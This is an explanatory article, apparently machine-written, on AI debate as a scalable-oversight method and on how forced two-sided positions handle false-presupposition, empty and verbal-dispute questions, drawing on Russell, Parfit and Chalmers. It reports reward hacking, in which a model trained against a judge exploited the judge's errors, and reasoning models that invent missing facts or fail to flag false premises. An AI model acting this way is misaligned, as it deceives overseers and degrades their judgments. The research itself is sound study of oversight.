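# Forced binary positions in AI debate on ill-posed and pluralistic questions

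## How AI debate works and why the two sides are usually fixed

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two AI models argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which model wins the reward. Its proponents hope that many rounds of debate will teach the models to give answers that hold up against an equally capable opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can keep supervising systems whose work they can no longer check themselves.

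In most experiments since then, the experimenter has assigned each debater an answer to defend, one true and one false. This works well for a physics problem or a question about the plot of a story, but less well for many philosophical questions. In the teletransportation thought experiment, for example, a machine scans a person's body, destroys it, and builds an exact copy on Mars out of new matter. Does the person survive? One model could argue that they do and another that they don't, and a judge could name a winner even if the question has no right answer.

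### The game of 2018

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question *q*.
2. Each agent states an answer, *a*₀ and *a*₁.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole record of question, answers and statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as probable as possible.

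Irving and colleagues suggest this instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge therefore chooses between agents, and only indirectly between answers. The debate is mainly a training device. After training, a model can stop after step 2 and give its answer.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debate follows the single line of argument that the two sides think will decide the question, instead of covering every consideration for and against every destination. If Alice had dropped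 Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough objection to her original answer.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, but an example shows why it might. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. Bob knows that her total is wrong, so he makes her say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob picks that half and has her divide it again. For a range of about a billion numbers, some thirty halvings leave a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Alice has to make a false claim at every stage, while Bob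 only has to pick a half where her count is wrong. If real arguments behave this way, the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The same reasoning underlies a theorem on how far an ideal debate can extend the range of questions that a judge with limited computing power can decide.

The method works on primes because a wrong total means at least one part is wrong, and the parts eventually become small enough to check. It is much less certain that a dispute about surviving teletransportation ever comes down to a step small enough to check.

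The five steps do not require the debaters to disagree. Irving and colleagues say at step 2 that the two answers "may be the same", and in a passage headed "No one is forced to lie" they distinguish their game from lawsuits and debating competitions, since its players choose what to argue for and may both argue for the same thing. Irving and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out a player whose job is to fool the judge: the designers do not know in advance what fooling the judge would consist of, and they do not want to train a model explicitly for deception. A debater may even say it does not know, provided it can defend that answer. If both debaters open with the same answer, one of them still has to lose, presumably the one that gives poorer reasons or gets caught in a mistake. An answer can be any sentence of moderate length, so a debater asked about the teletransporter would not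 have to choose between yes and no.

The experiments Irving and colleagues ran were narrower. In the main one, two players, both programs, saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, did not. Each player named a digit, and then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in all. The judge saw only those pixels and favoured whichever of the two digits fitted them better. One player was always honest and the other always lied, although the liar could pick any of the nine wrong digits. When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When the six pixels came from a debate in which the liar had to commit to its digit beforehand, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% for debate.

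The researchers expected the best play to consist of two honest agents, but they made one agent lie to test whether honesty would win. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every available liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a model trained to play well would find it. For a similar game in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, they recommended assigning the sides at random, because people are inclined to be honest and two honest players would leave nothing to test. In both games, the question about the picture had a correct answer, which the experimenters knew.

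### Why later experimenters assign the answers

Assigning answers became the usual practice. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) departed from the 2018 design in this way in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They used reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and gave the story to the debaters but not to the judge. In most of their debates, the debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team, who stood in for capable AI systems. Because the answers were assigned, one debater always argued for the correct answer and the other for the incorrect one, so the experimenters could count how often the judge chose correctly.

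If debaters could choose their own sides, both might choose the same answer. The judge would then be right or wrong regardless of skill, so the debate would provide no evidence on whether a judge can tell a true case from a false one. Assigning one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one also means that a judge who guesses will score 50% on average, which makes any improvement easy to see.

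The scoring also depends on an answer key. The judge in this experiment divided 100% between the two answers, and the score was the base-2 logarithm of the share placed on the correct one, minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge requested. Before that penalty, a judge who stayed at 50% scored −1, and one who put 90% on the correct answer scored about −0.15. The formula gives no score if neither answer is correct.

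Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert, the consultant, argues for an answer without an opponent while the judge asks questions. The experimenter assigns the answer here too, and in half the sessions it is wrong. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge has the same amount of text to read. Consultancy represents a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce whatever they rate highly, whether or not it is true. With human debaters and consultants, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies. With GPT-4 arguing, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to tell which method did better.

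Assigning sides also weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. A consultant that has to defend a falsehood half the time is a worse adviser than a model free to say what it thinks, so debate may look good partly because it is compared with a poor alternative. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, call this requirement to defend falsehoods "forced false advocacy" and remove it from both sides of the comparison. Their consultant argues for its own solution. In their debates, one model, the proposer, also argues for its own solution, and a second model, the critic, decides whether to agree with it.

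These designs are either assigned debates, in which the experimenter gives each debater the answer it must defend, or open debates, in which at least one debater chooses its answer. In an open debate that Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried in 2024, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, whereas the design of Elasky and colleagues lets both debaters choose and allows both to win.

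The reward can also push a debater into opposition when no one has assigned it a side. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a generator write its own solution to a mathematics problem and a critic respond to it. The judge model voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the remainder, so six favourable votes gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One of the two prompts they tried told the critic to confirm correct solutions. But a critic that does so persuasively lowers its own reward, so it has an incentive to object even when the solution is correct.

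Assigning positions to debaters remains common in the newest work. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, one true and one false, and gave one to each debater. They also required every argument to follow from a general stance that matched the assigned statement, because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and put the same content in different words. The 2018 rules allowed debaters to agree.

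### Debate for questions without an answer key

To test whether debate works, experimenters need ground truth, an independently known correct answer, but people want to use debate for tasks that have none. Kenton and colleagues say that if correct labels existed, one would train on them directly. They kept the labels for their mathematics problems out of debate training and used them only to measure the results. The tasks where they see a need for debate include open-ended research and "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs".

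Philosophy is an extreme case of this shortage. A developer can train a model on mathematics by checking its final answers and on programming by running its code, but nobody has a list of correct answers about personal identity. Training a model on readers' ratings of its philosophical arguments would teach it to write what readers find convincing. The same difficulty affects plans to hand AI safety research over to AI systems. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the conceptual parts of that research will be harder to evaluate than the experimental parts, because having people think about a result is a comparatively weak check. He holds in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that success may still require a lot of this conceptual work. Debate is attractive here because it needs only a judge to reach a verdict.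 An equally clever opponent has an incentive to find the flaw in a clever but bad argument and show it to a judge who would have missed it.

It is an open question whether debate can do this job. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) concludes that developers will have to train AI researchers on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and treats scalable oversight as one of two leading ways to do it. The accompanying post of the same name adds that debate may fail at this because it lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence that are not independent of one another. Not everyone who worked on debate had philosophy in mind. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) gave the aim as correctly answering "factual questions no human could otherwise answer". Irving and colleagues wanted experiments on moral questions but left them for later. They thought it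 easy to believe that debate works for questions about cats and dogs while doubting that it works for moral ones.

Research on debate has grown since. In 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's UK AISI, set out other conditions, including "good human input", that would have to hold before debate could support an argument that an advanced system is safe. The institute announced plans for a large expansion of debate research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues theorists' search for rules under which honest debaters provably win. Their models treat a debate as a check on whether an output is correct. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), for example, the AI is supposed to compute a function *f*, and the judge decides whether the debate proves that the answer to *x* is *y*. The model assumes that such an *f* exists,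 which is in doubt for the teletransporter question.

The experimental results are mixed but improving. In a mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained against the judge alone soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. Debate largely prevented this, and its peak accuracy on unseen problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the model trained against the judge alone. This required a limit on the length of the critic's replies, because without one the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Carro and colleagues found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Weaker models acting as judges gained little in most settings and sometimes did worse.

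All of these percentages come from questions with a known answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) is the main experiment that instead used subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters had any ground truth. Debate experiments usually define lying as defending the answer marked as wrong. Because these questions had no such answer, the experimenters first recorded what each model believed, then counted a debater as lying when it argued against that belief. This design can be used to study persuasion and sincerity, but it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy.

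### How the questions are chosen

Experimenters who need one right answer choose questions that have one, which excludes the cases where a forced choice would do the most damage. The clearest account of this comes from work at OpenAI in late 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. An honest debater defended the correct answer, and an opponent defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew that exactly one of the two was trying to be helpful and truthful. One of the team's criteria for a question was that, for anyone who understands the problem, "there is clearly one right answer".

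While working out the dishonest side's arguments, Barnes and colleagues noticed that several promising questions were underspecified and that a fairly reasonable case existed for a different answer. They found this flaw by having to argue for the "wrong" side, which suggests that adversarial argument is useful. But the team was testing debate on questions with settled answers, so it changed the set-up until only one correct answer remained. This is usually possible in physics, where one can add that the water is fresh or that the bubble stays sealed until the ice has melted. It is hard to see what added detail would settle the teletransporter case, because the story already says what happens to the body and what arrives on Mars, and people who accept all of it still disagree about whether the traveller survives.

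Michael and colleagues filtered the questions about their stories differently. They kept only those that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly and that most annotators with 45 seconds had got wrong. These conditions select for difficult questions, but they also exclude from the debates any question on which careful readers disagree.

Several people had checked the questions for a single right answer, but some doubtful ones still got through. After each debate the debaters rated how correct the official answer was. In 10% of cases they chose the middle of the scale, meaning totally ambiguous or arguable, and in another 3% they thought the official answer was probably or definitely wrong. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that even an ideal judge would reach only about 92.5% accuracy. They also attributed 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates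 to a bad question, meaning one that assumed something untrue or whose official answer was plainly mistaken. That is only about three debates, too few to support a general rate.

A judge can still score well on an ambiguous question. Michael and colleagues told their judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so debates on ambiguous questions became debates about what the writer probably meant. They point out that this approach fails when people ask a debating system their own questions, because there is no marked answer to guess and the question's meaning depends on who is asking and why. They suggest that debaters might need to question the judge before committing to an answer, but warn that a debater could then persuade the judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

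## Questions that rest on a false or confused assumption

A question's presupposition is something that must be true for any of the offered answers to be right. "Have you stopped smoking?" presupposes that you used to smoke. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what goes wrong when a presupposition is false, and they disagree about what an honest person should reply.

### The King of France

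The standard example is the question "Is the present King of France bald?", which falsely assumes that France has a king. Suppose an experimenter assigns "yes" to one debater and "no" to the other. "Yes" is plainly not true, but it is less obvious whether "no" is.

On the analysis that Bertrand Russell gave in *On Denoting* (1905), it can be. He takes "The present King of France is bald" to combine three claims: at least one person is now King of France, at most one person is, and that person is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false. Its denial has two readings, depending on how much of the sentence the "not" covers:

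- There is exactly one King of France, and he is not bald. This is false, because there is no king.
- It is not the case that there is exactly one King of France and he is bald. This is true.

The second reading let Russell keep the rule that either a sentence or its denial must be true, even though the king is neither among the things that are bald nor among the things that aren't.

P. F. Strawson rejected this analysis in "On Referring" (1950). A person who utters the sentence is trying to pick someone out and then describe him. Without a king, the first step fails, so the speaker has not described anyone. As the University of San Diego's *Strawson on Referring* puts it, "the question of truth or falsity cannot even arise." Russell held that the sentence entails that there is a king, while Strawson held that it presupposes this (Cohen 2008).

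Russell's and Strawson's views differ on whether a debater can honestly defend "no" as the answer to "Is the present king of France bald?" If Russell is right, the debater can argue that the answer is no because there is no such king, and it deserves to win. If Strawson is right, that argument abandons the assigned answer, since the lack of a king is no better a reason for "no" than for "yes", and neither debater deserves to win. On both views, a debater that defends "no" by describing the king's thick hair is saying something untrue. But a verdict of "no" doesn't show which argument won, so someone who sees only the verdict may conclude that France has a king with hair.

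Ordinary usage doesn't decide between them. *Is There a Uniform Explanation for Strawsonian Contrast Cases?* compares the sentence about the bald king with "New Zealand was visited yesterday by the king of France", which simply sounds false. A judge might therefore accept "no" to a question about the visit but hesitate over "no" to the question about baldness, although neither king exists. Replying to Strawson in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Russell called the matter "a purely verbal question" and said he found it more convenient to define "false" so that every meaningful sentence is either true or false. Someone designing a debate can also treat the label as a convention, but under either label the rules should let a debater say that there is no king and get credit for it.

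### Corrective answers and false dichotomies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* summarises an influential version of erotetic logic, the logic of questions, that Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel worked out in 1976. A direct answer is one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", whether or not it is true. A question presupposes a statement if and only if that statement must be true for the question to have a true direct answer. A corrective answer denies a presupposition, and Belnap and Steel do not count it as a direct answer.

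The question "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has two direct answers, yes and no. It presupposes that the meeting took place, so "The meeting did not take place" is a corrective answer. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" can be read as offering three direct answers, in which case the corrective answer is that he lives in none of them.

Theorists disagree about which replies count as answers, and about whether every question has a definite set of direct answers. An assigned debate avoids this difficulty because the experimenter writes down the two answers, *A* and *B*, in advance. A false dichotomy can then be defined exactly as a question for which neither *A* nor *B* is true. Usually this happens because both answers require a presupposition *P* to be true, and *P* is false.

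"Is the largest prime number odd or even?" is a false dichotomy. Both answers require a largest prime, and Euclid proved that there isn't one. A debater assigned "odd" can still argue strongly that 2 is the only even prime and that the largest prime must be greater than 2. A judge who had never heard of Euclid's proof would probably find this decisive and confidently reach the wrong verdict. The debater assigned "even" could bring up the proof, but it refutes both answers, so a judge who has to pick one can't act on it.

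Experimenters can avoid false dichotomies by pairing an answer with its plain denial. "There is a largest prime and it is odd" and "It is not the case that there is a largest prime and it is odd" can't both be false in Russell's logic. But the second answer doesn't distinguish between the largest prime being even and there being no largest prime. An assigned debate also presupposes that *A* and *B* aren't both right, which fails for pluralistic questions because they have more than one defensible answer.

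A third answer is any answer outside the offered pair, and a corrective answer is one kind. Some third answers go further and recommend dissolution, which means withdrawing or replacing the question.

### The charge that a question is meaningless

Everyone understands what it would mean for France to have a bald king. Some philosophers have made a more serious complaint about philosophical questions, that their words don't form a question at all. *Presupposition* (Rumfitt, 1998) draws a matching distinction between false presuppositions that leave a statement neither true nor false and those that mean the speaker has failed to make a statement.

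Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Tractatus* (1921) that most philosophical questions are nonsensical, so we can't answer them and can only point out that they are nonsense. *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives the example of saying that it is five o'clock on the sun. The words are familiar, but we fix the time of day by the sun's position in the sky, which gives us no way to tell the time on the sun itself. Better instruments therefore wouldn't help us find out whether it is morning or afternoon there.

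Rudolf Carnap gave a more systematic argument in "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology" (1950). To talk about numbers or physical objects, we adopt what he calls a linguistic framework, a set of expressions and rules for deciding which statements to accept. We use these rules to answer questions inside the framework. We can calculate whether there is a prime number above one hundred, and we can even conclude that there are numbers, since five is one. Philosophers who ask whether numbers *really* exist want more than this trivial answer. They are asking about the framework as a whole, and its rules can't settle that question. Carnap concludes that this external question has no factual content and calls it a pseudo-question. He thinks we should instead ask the practical question of whether it is useful to talk in terms of numbers, and the answer to that may depend on the purpose and come in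 degrees.

W. V. Quine replied that there is no sharp line between adopting a language and accepting a theory. Scientists who accept that there are electrons weigh usefulness and simplicity as well as evidence. If Quine is right, "Do numbers exist?" may be the same sort of question as "Do electrons exist?", though unusually general, and Carnap has no grounds for dismissing it. Critics also objected that Carnap's approach assumes a claim has factual content only if evidence or the rules of the language could settle it, and that it is hard to see how this assumption meets its own standard.

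In a debate, a claim that the question is meaningless would be harder to judge than a claim that it has a false presupposition. A debater can prove to the judge that there is no largest prime, because that is a claim about numbers. But if a sentence is meaningless, its denial is meaningless too, so the debater has to talk about the words and show that nobody has a way of applying them to the case. A debater whose assigned side was losing could also call almost any abstract question meaningless.

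### Parfit's empty questions

Derek Parfit made a milder claim about personal identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he calls a question empty if we could know everything that happened without answering it, because its possible answers only describe the same facts in different ways. He gives the example of a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club or founded a new one just like it? If the old rules don't cover the case, there is nothing more to find out. The question is meaningful, and nobody is wrong about what happened, but neither answer is better supported than the other.

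Parfit thinks the question of whether the traveller survives teletransportation can be empty in the same way. The argument has five steps.

1. A person isn't a separate thing, such as a soul, that exists in addition to a body, a brain and a series of physical and mental events.
2. Whether someone survives can therefore depend only on how these bodies, brains and events are connected over time.
3. The story already gives all the connections. No matter travels to Mars, but the person who steps out there has the traveller's memories, character and plans because the machine copied the traveller's brain.
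4. So "The traveller survived" and "The traveller died and a copy took their place" are two descriptions of one course of events.
5. The question of which description is true is empty. We can decide how to talk about the case, but we wouldn't be discovering anything by doing so.

Parfit then asks what matters in survival. He argues that it is psychological continuity, the overlapping links of memory, intention and character. The traveller keeps all of these, so Parfit advises regarding the trip as about as good as ordinary survival. He dissolves the question of whether the traveller survives and replaces it with whether the traveller has any reason to fear the machine.

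Another of Parfit's cases supports the claim that such questions can be empty. In a range of hypothetical operations, surgeons replace more and more of a person's cells with cells modelled on Greta Garbo's. The patient obviously survives the smallest operation, but the largest produces a copy of Garbo. If survival is always a definite matter, a few extra cells somewhere in the range make the difference between life and death, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

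The main opponents of this argument reject step 1. Richard Swinburne, for example, holds that survival is a further fact, beyond all the physical and psychological connections. This view strongly appeals to anyone who imagines pressing the button. I may wake up on Mars, or I may never experience anything again, and these seem to be two different futures even if nobody else could tell them apart. If they are, step 3 leaves out the most important fact, and the question has a right answer, though perhaps nobody can discover it. A defender of this view can accept that there is a sharp line in the Garbo cases and say that we don't know where it falls.

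Parfit replies that we have no evidence for facts of this kind, though we might have had some. If a woman in Japan had detailed and accurate memories of a Bronze Age warrior's life, and many similar cases turned up, we might have reason to believe that something passes from one body to another.

Eric Olson and other philosophers who think that we are human animals can agree that there are no souls and that the story leaves nothing out, but object to the argument at a later point. On their view, the traveller was the animal that walked into the machine, and the machine killed that animal, so the traveller is dead. Steps 4 and 5 follow only if our concept of a person leaves the case open, which these philosophers deny.

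A debater who says that the question is empty is therefore taking a substantive position that may be false. Its truth depends on whether there is a further fact and on what kind of thing a person is, and an opponent can attack it on both points.

### Telling a bad question from a hard one

If debaters are allowed to challenge a question, the judge has to distinguish ill-posed questions, for which none of the offered answers is right as it stands, from questions that are only difficult. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) draws a related distinction for language models, between questions that are unanswerable in themselves, such as "When did the war end?" with no war specified, and well-posed questions that a particular model will probably get wrong. People disagree about whether many philosophical questions are ill-posed or only difficult.

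One test is to imagine an informant who knows every fact and tells us all the relevant ones without using the disputed words.

- One of the offered answers turns out to be right. The question was merely hard. Nobody may ever calculate whether digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of pi is odd or even, but the definition of pi settles it.
- Something the informant says contradicts an assumption that both answers need, as Euclid's proof does for the largest prime. The question was a false dichotomy.
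- The informant first has to ask which war we mean. The question was underspecified, and more detail would repair it.
- We know everything that happened and could still give either answer without making a mistake. The question is empty, like the one about the club, or the dispute is only about how to use a word.

The test doesn't settle the teletransporter case, because Swinburne thinks the informant would have to report where the traveller's soul went, and Parfit thinks there is no such fact to report. But it does show that they should argue next about whether that fact exists.

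In a debate, a judge could ask each debater what discovery would show that the other side was right. If neither can name one, the question may be empty. Their failure to answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are bad at predicting what science will be able to discover. In 1835 Auguste Comte declared that we could never learn the chemical composition of the stars, and within about 25 years chemists and physicists were determining it from starlight.

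### Whether models notice bad questions

A model can't correct a false presupposition in a debate if it doesn't notice it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets mixed with answerable ones. It distinguishes six reasons not to answer: the answer is unknown, the question has a false premise, the answer depends on personal viewpoint, the model's information may be out of date, the context leaves out a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. In one example, the user gives a dog's medicine dose per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without stating its weight. A model passed if it declined to answer definitively, by admitting ignorance, asking for clarification or pointing out the problem.

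The 20 models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, did well on questions with unknown answers but struggled with all the other kinds. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often invented information missing from the questions, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so.

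Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, where declining to answer earns no reward. The team also examined a model at successive stages of its training and found that it abstained less after the stage that used such rewards.

Newer results on false premises are a little better. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. They counted a response as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one, or stayed neutral on one that fact-checkers had labelled mixed. The mixed claims are especially relevant to debate, because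 neither "true" nor "false" is the right answer.

| Model | False claims: little or no reasoning | False claims: with reasoning | Mixed claims: little or no reasoning | Mixed claims: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 25.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 22.1% | 17.5% |
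| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Reasoning helped every model reject false claims, though the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of them. When the user demanded an article with evidence, the failure rate was 37% to 70%. Accuracy on mixed claims was poor throughout, and it was lower with reasoning in four of the six models. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning made the models take sides more often, which helps when one side is right but leads to errors when neither is.

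A test of outright nonsense shows that these failures aren't inevitable. Gostev, in *BullshitBench*, wrote questions that use real technical terms from fields such as law, medicine and physics but make no sense. Arena reports results for 100 of them on 88 model configurations, with three AI models grading the replies. The share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, though its score calls for some caution because it was also one of the graders. OpenAI's best result was 48%, for GPT-5.4. More reasoning often made no difference, and in several model families it made the results worse. Such a wide spread between capable models suggests that training makes much of the difference. *Abstain-R1* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Its 3-billion-parameter model, trained to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was wrong with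 them, matched or beat much larger ones.

Every question in the nonsense test was bad, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. This matters because most questions people ask are fine. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) examined systems that list a question's presuppositions and check each one, and found that they also rejected true presuppositions that they couldn't prove, which made their answers to ordinary questions worse. A debater rewarded for spotting bad questions could easily learn to reject true presuppositions too.

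Models also detect some false premises much less reliably than others. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem asks for a total in dollars but never gives a price. When the researchers added that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When they added an invented price of $3 each, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. That answer is defensible as a conditional one, since the question began "Given that". But on questions about a text, models sometimes claimed that the passage itself contained the invented premise. The models detected missing information when it prevented an answer, but accepted a false premise when it let them produce one. The presupposition that there is a largest prime is of the second kind, because a debater can reason from it.

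The false premises in these tests are mostly factual errors that someone could catch by looking them up. *XYBench* (2026) tests mistaken assumptions about how to approach a problem, which checking individual facts would not catch, and claims to be the first benchmark to do so. The mistake Carnap saw in asking "Do numbers exist?" is closer to this kind, because a model could get every fact about numbers right and still not notice that the question might need replacing.

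## Disputes about words and arguments that exploit ambiguity

In a verbal dispute, people disagree only because they use a word differently. The best-known example comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture the American philosopher William James published in 1907. James came back from a walk to find his camping party arguing about a man who runs around a tree to see a squirrel on the other side of the trunk. The squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the campers disagreed about whether he goes round the squirrel.

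The campers were evenly split over whether the man goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James's vote. He replied that it depends on what they mean by "going round". If it means passing from north of the squirrel to its east, south and west, then north again, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left and in front again, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Most of the campers were satisfied, but one or two called this a "shuffling evasion" and said they meant plain English "round". The judge of an assigned debate can't answer as James did and has to pick a side.

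When a dispute was stubborn, James recommended asking what practical difference it would make if one side rather than the other were right. If it would make none, he thought the dispute was idle. But there may be a difference that nobody has discovered yet, as with Comte and the stars.

### Barring the word

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more careful definition in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Two people have a verbal dispute over a sentence if they disagree about it only because they disagree about what some expression in it means.

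On this definition, a verbal dispute can have a right answer. Suppose both campers want to use "go round" as other English speakers do, and English speakers use it only in the compass sense. The camper who says no is then mistaken, but only about English, because the campers still agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. If an experimenter used this question in a debate, with "yes" as the ground truth, and judges usually chose "yes", the result would show that the judges know some English.

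The definition also applies to a dispute between particular people, not to a question by itself. Two people who agree that the man circled some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse may argue over the same sentence that divided the campers, but their dispute is about the animal. An experimenter therefore can't always remove verbal disputes by inspecting the questions beforehand. Assigning sides may even create them, because a debater that has to defend "yes" about the squirrel has a strong incentive to adopt the compass sense, and its opponent to adopt the other.

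People often can't define their words well enough to tell whether they mean the same thing. Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require definitions, which he calls the method of elimination:

1. Forbid both sides to use the contested word, along with its synonyms.
2. Ask them to state something they still disagree about, in the words that remain, that was part of the original dispute.
3. If they can, and the new disagreement isn't itself verbal, the original dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

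Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet would probably fail this test, because without the word "planet" they would probably agree about its size, orbit and neighbours. A dispute about whether O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted in 1995, was a murderer would probably pass, because without the word "murderer" people can still disagree about whether he attacked his former wife with a knife.

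For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers replaces the contested word with two new ones. Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. If they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their dispute is real, and the new terms make it clearer. If they agree about how much responsibility goes with each kind of freedom and how valuable each kind is, they were probably arguing about the word "freedom".

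Someone may object that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom, much as James's campers insisted on plain English "round". Chalmers replies that a study of how people use the word could settle this, and that nothing else depends on the answer. He imagines that someone will pay a prize only if the man goes round the squirrel. The answer now matters, but people would find it by investigating what "go round" means, since everyone already knows how the man moved.

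The test gives different results for different opponents in the teletransporter dispute. Let survive₁ mean that someone continues to have the traveller's memories, intentions and character, and survive₂ mean that the traveller's living body continues. Parfit and Olson can agree that the traveller survives₁ and does not survive₂. If they also agree about whether the traveller has any reason to fear the machine, it is hard to say what they still disagree about. Parfit and Swinburne still have something to argue about, because they can ask, without using the word "survive", whether the traveller's soul goes to Mars.

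### When no other words are left

The test has an exception that is important in philosophy. Suppose a follower of Kant thinks an act is right if it respects certain duties, while a consequentialist thinks it is right if it has the best results. If we bar the word "right", they can still argue about what people ought to do. If we also bar "ought" and every other moral term, they can no longer state their dispute. They may agree completely about what each act involves and what would follow from it. By the rule for Pluto, their dispute should be verbal, but it would be strange to conclude that they never disagreed about morality.

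Chalmers argues that people can have a real disagreement even if they lack the words to restate it without the disputed term. He gives the example of a language whose only descriptive word is "tall". If we barred that word, its speakers couldn't state a disagreement about anyone's height, but they might still have one. He calls a concept bedrock if it can give rise to real disputes that nobody can restate in more basic terms. His main candidates are the concepts behind "ought", "conscious" and "exist".

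Philosophers disagree about which concepts belong on this list. For example, rephrasing the question of whether mice are conscious as whether there is something it is like to be a mouse hardly explains it. Daniel Dennett held that once we know what an animal can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers thinks the further question is real. Barring the word "conscious" can't decide between them. If nobody could state the further question without it, Dennett would take that as proof that nothing is left to discuss, while Chalmers would conclude that the word has no substitute.

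Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to recognise a bedrock concept. He counts it as some evidence if a concept keeps appearing in analyses of other concepts and resists analysis itself. He also thinks claims that a concept is bedrock are rarely plausible. If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle and still disagree about whether it is a car, nobody should conclude that "car" is bedrock. But he includes "I" among the candidates, which reopens the dispute between Parfit and Olson. A traveller who knows exactly what will happen to every atom can still ask, "Will I be the one who wakes up on Mars?" If "I" is bedrock, this may be a real question that nobody can put in other words.

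A judge can therefore learn something from the test when the debaters find a disagreement that doesn't involve the contested word. If they find none, the judge still doesn't know whether the dispute was empty or unusually deep.

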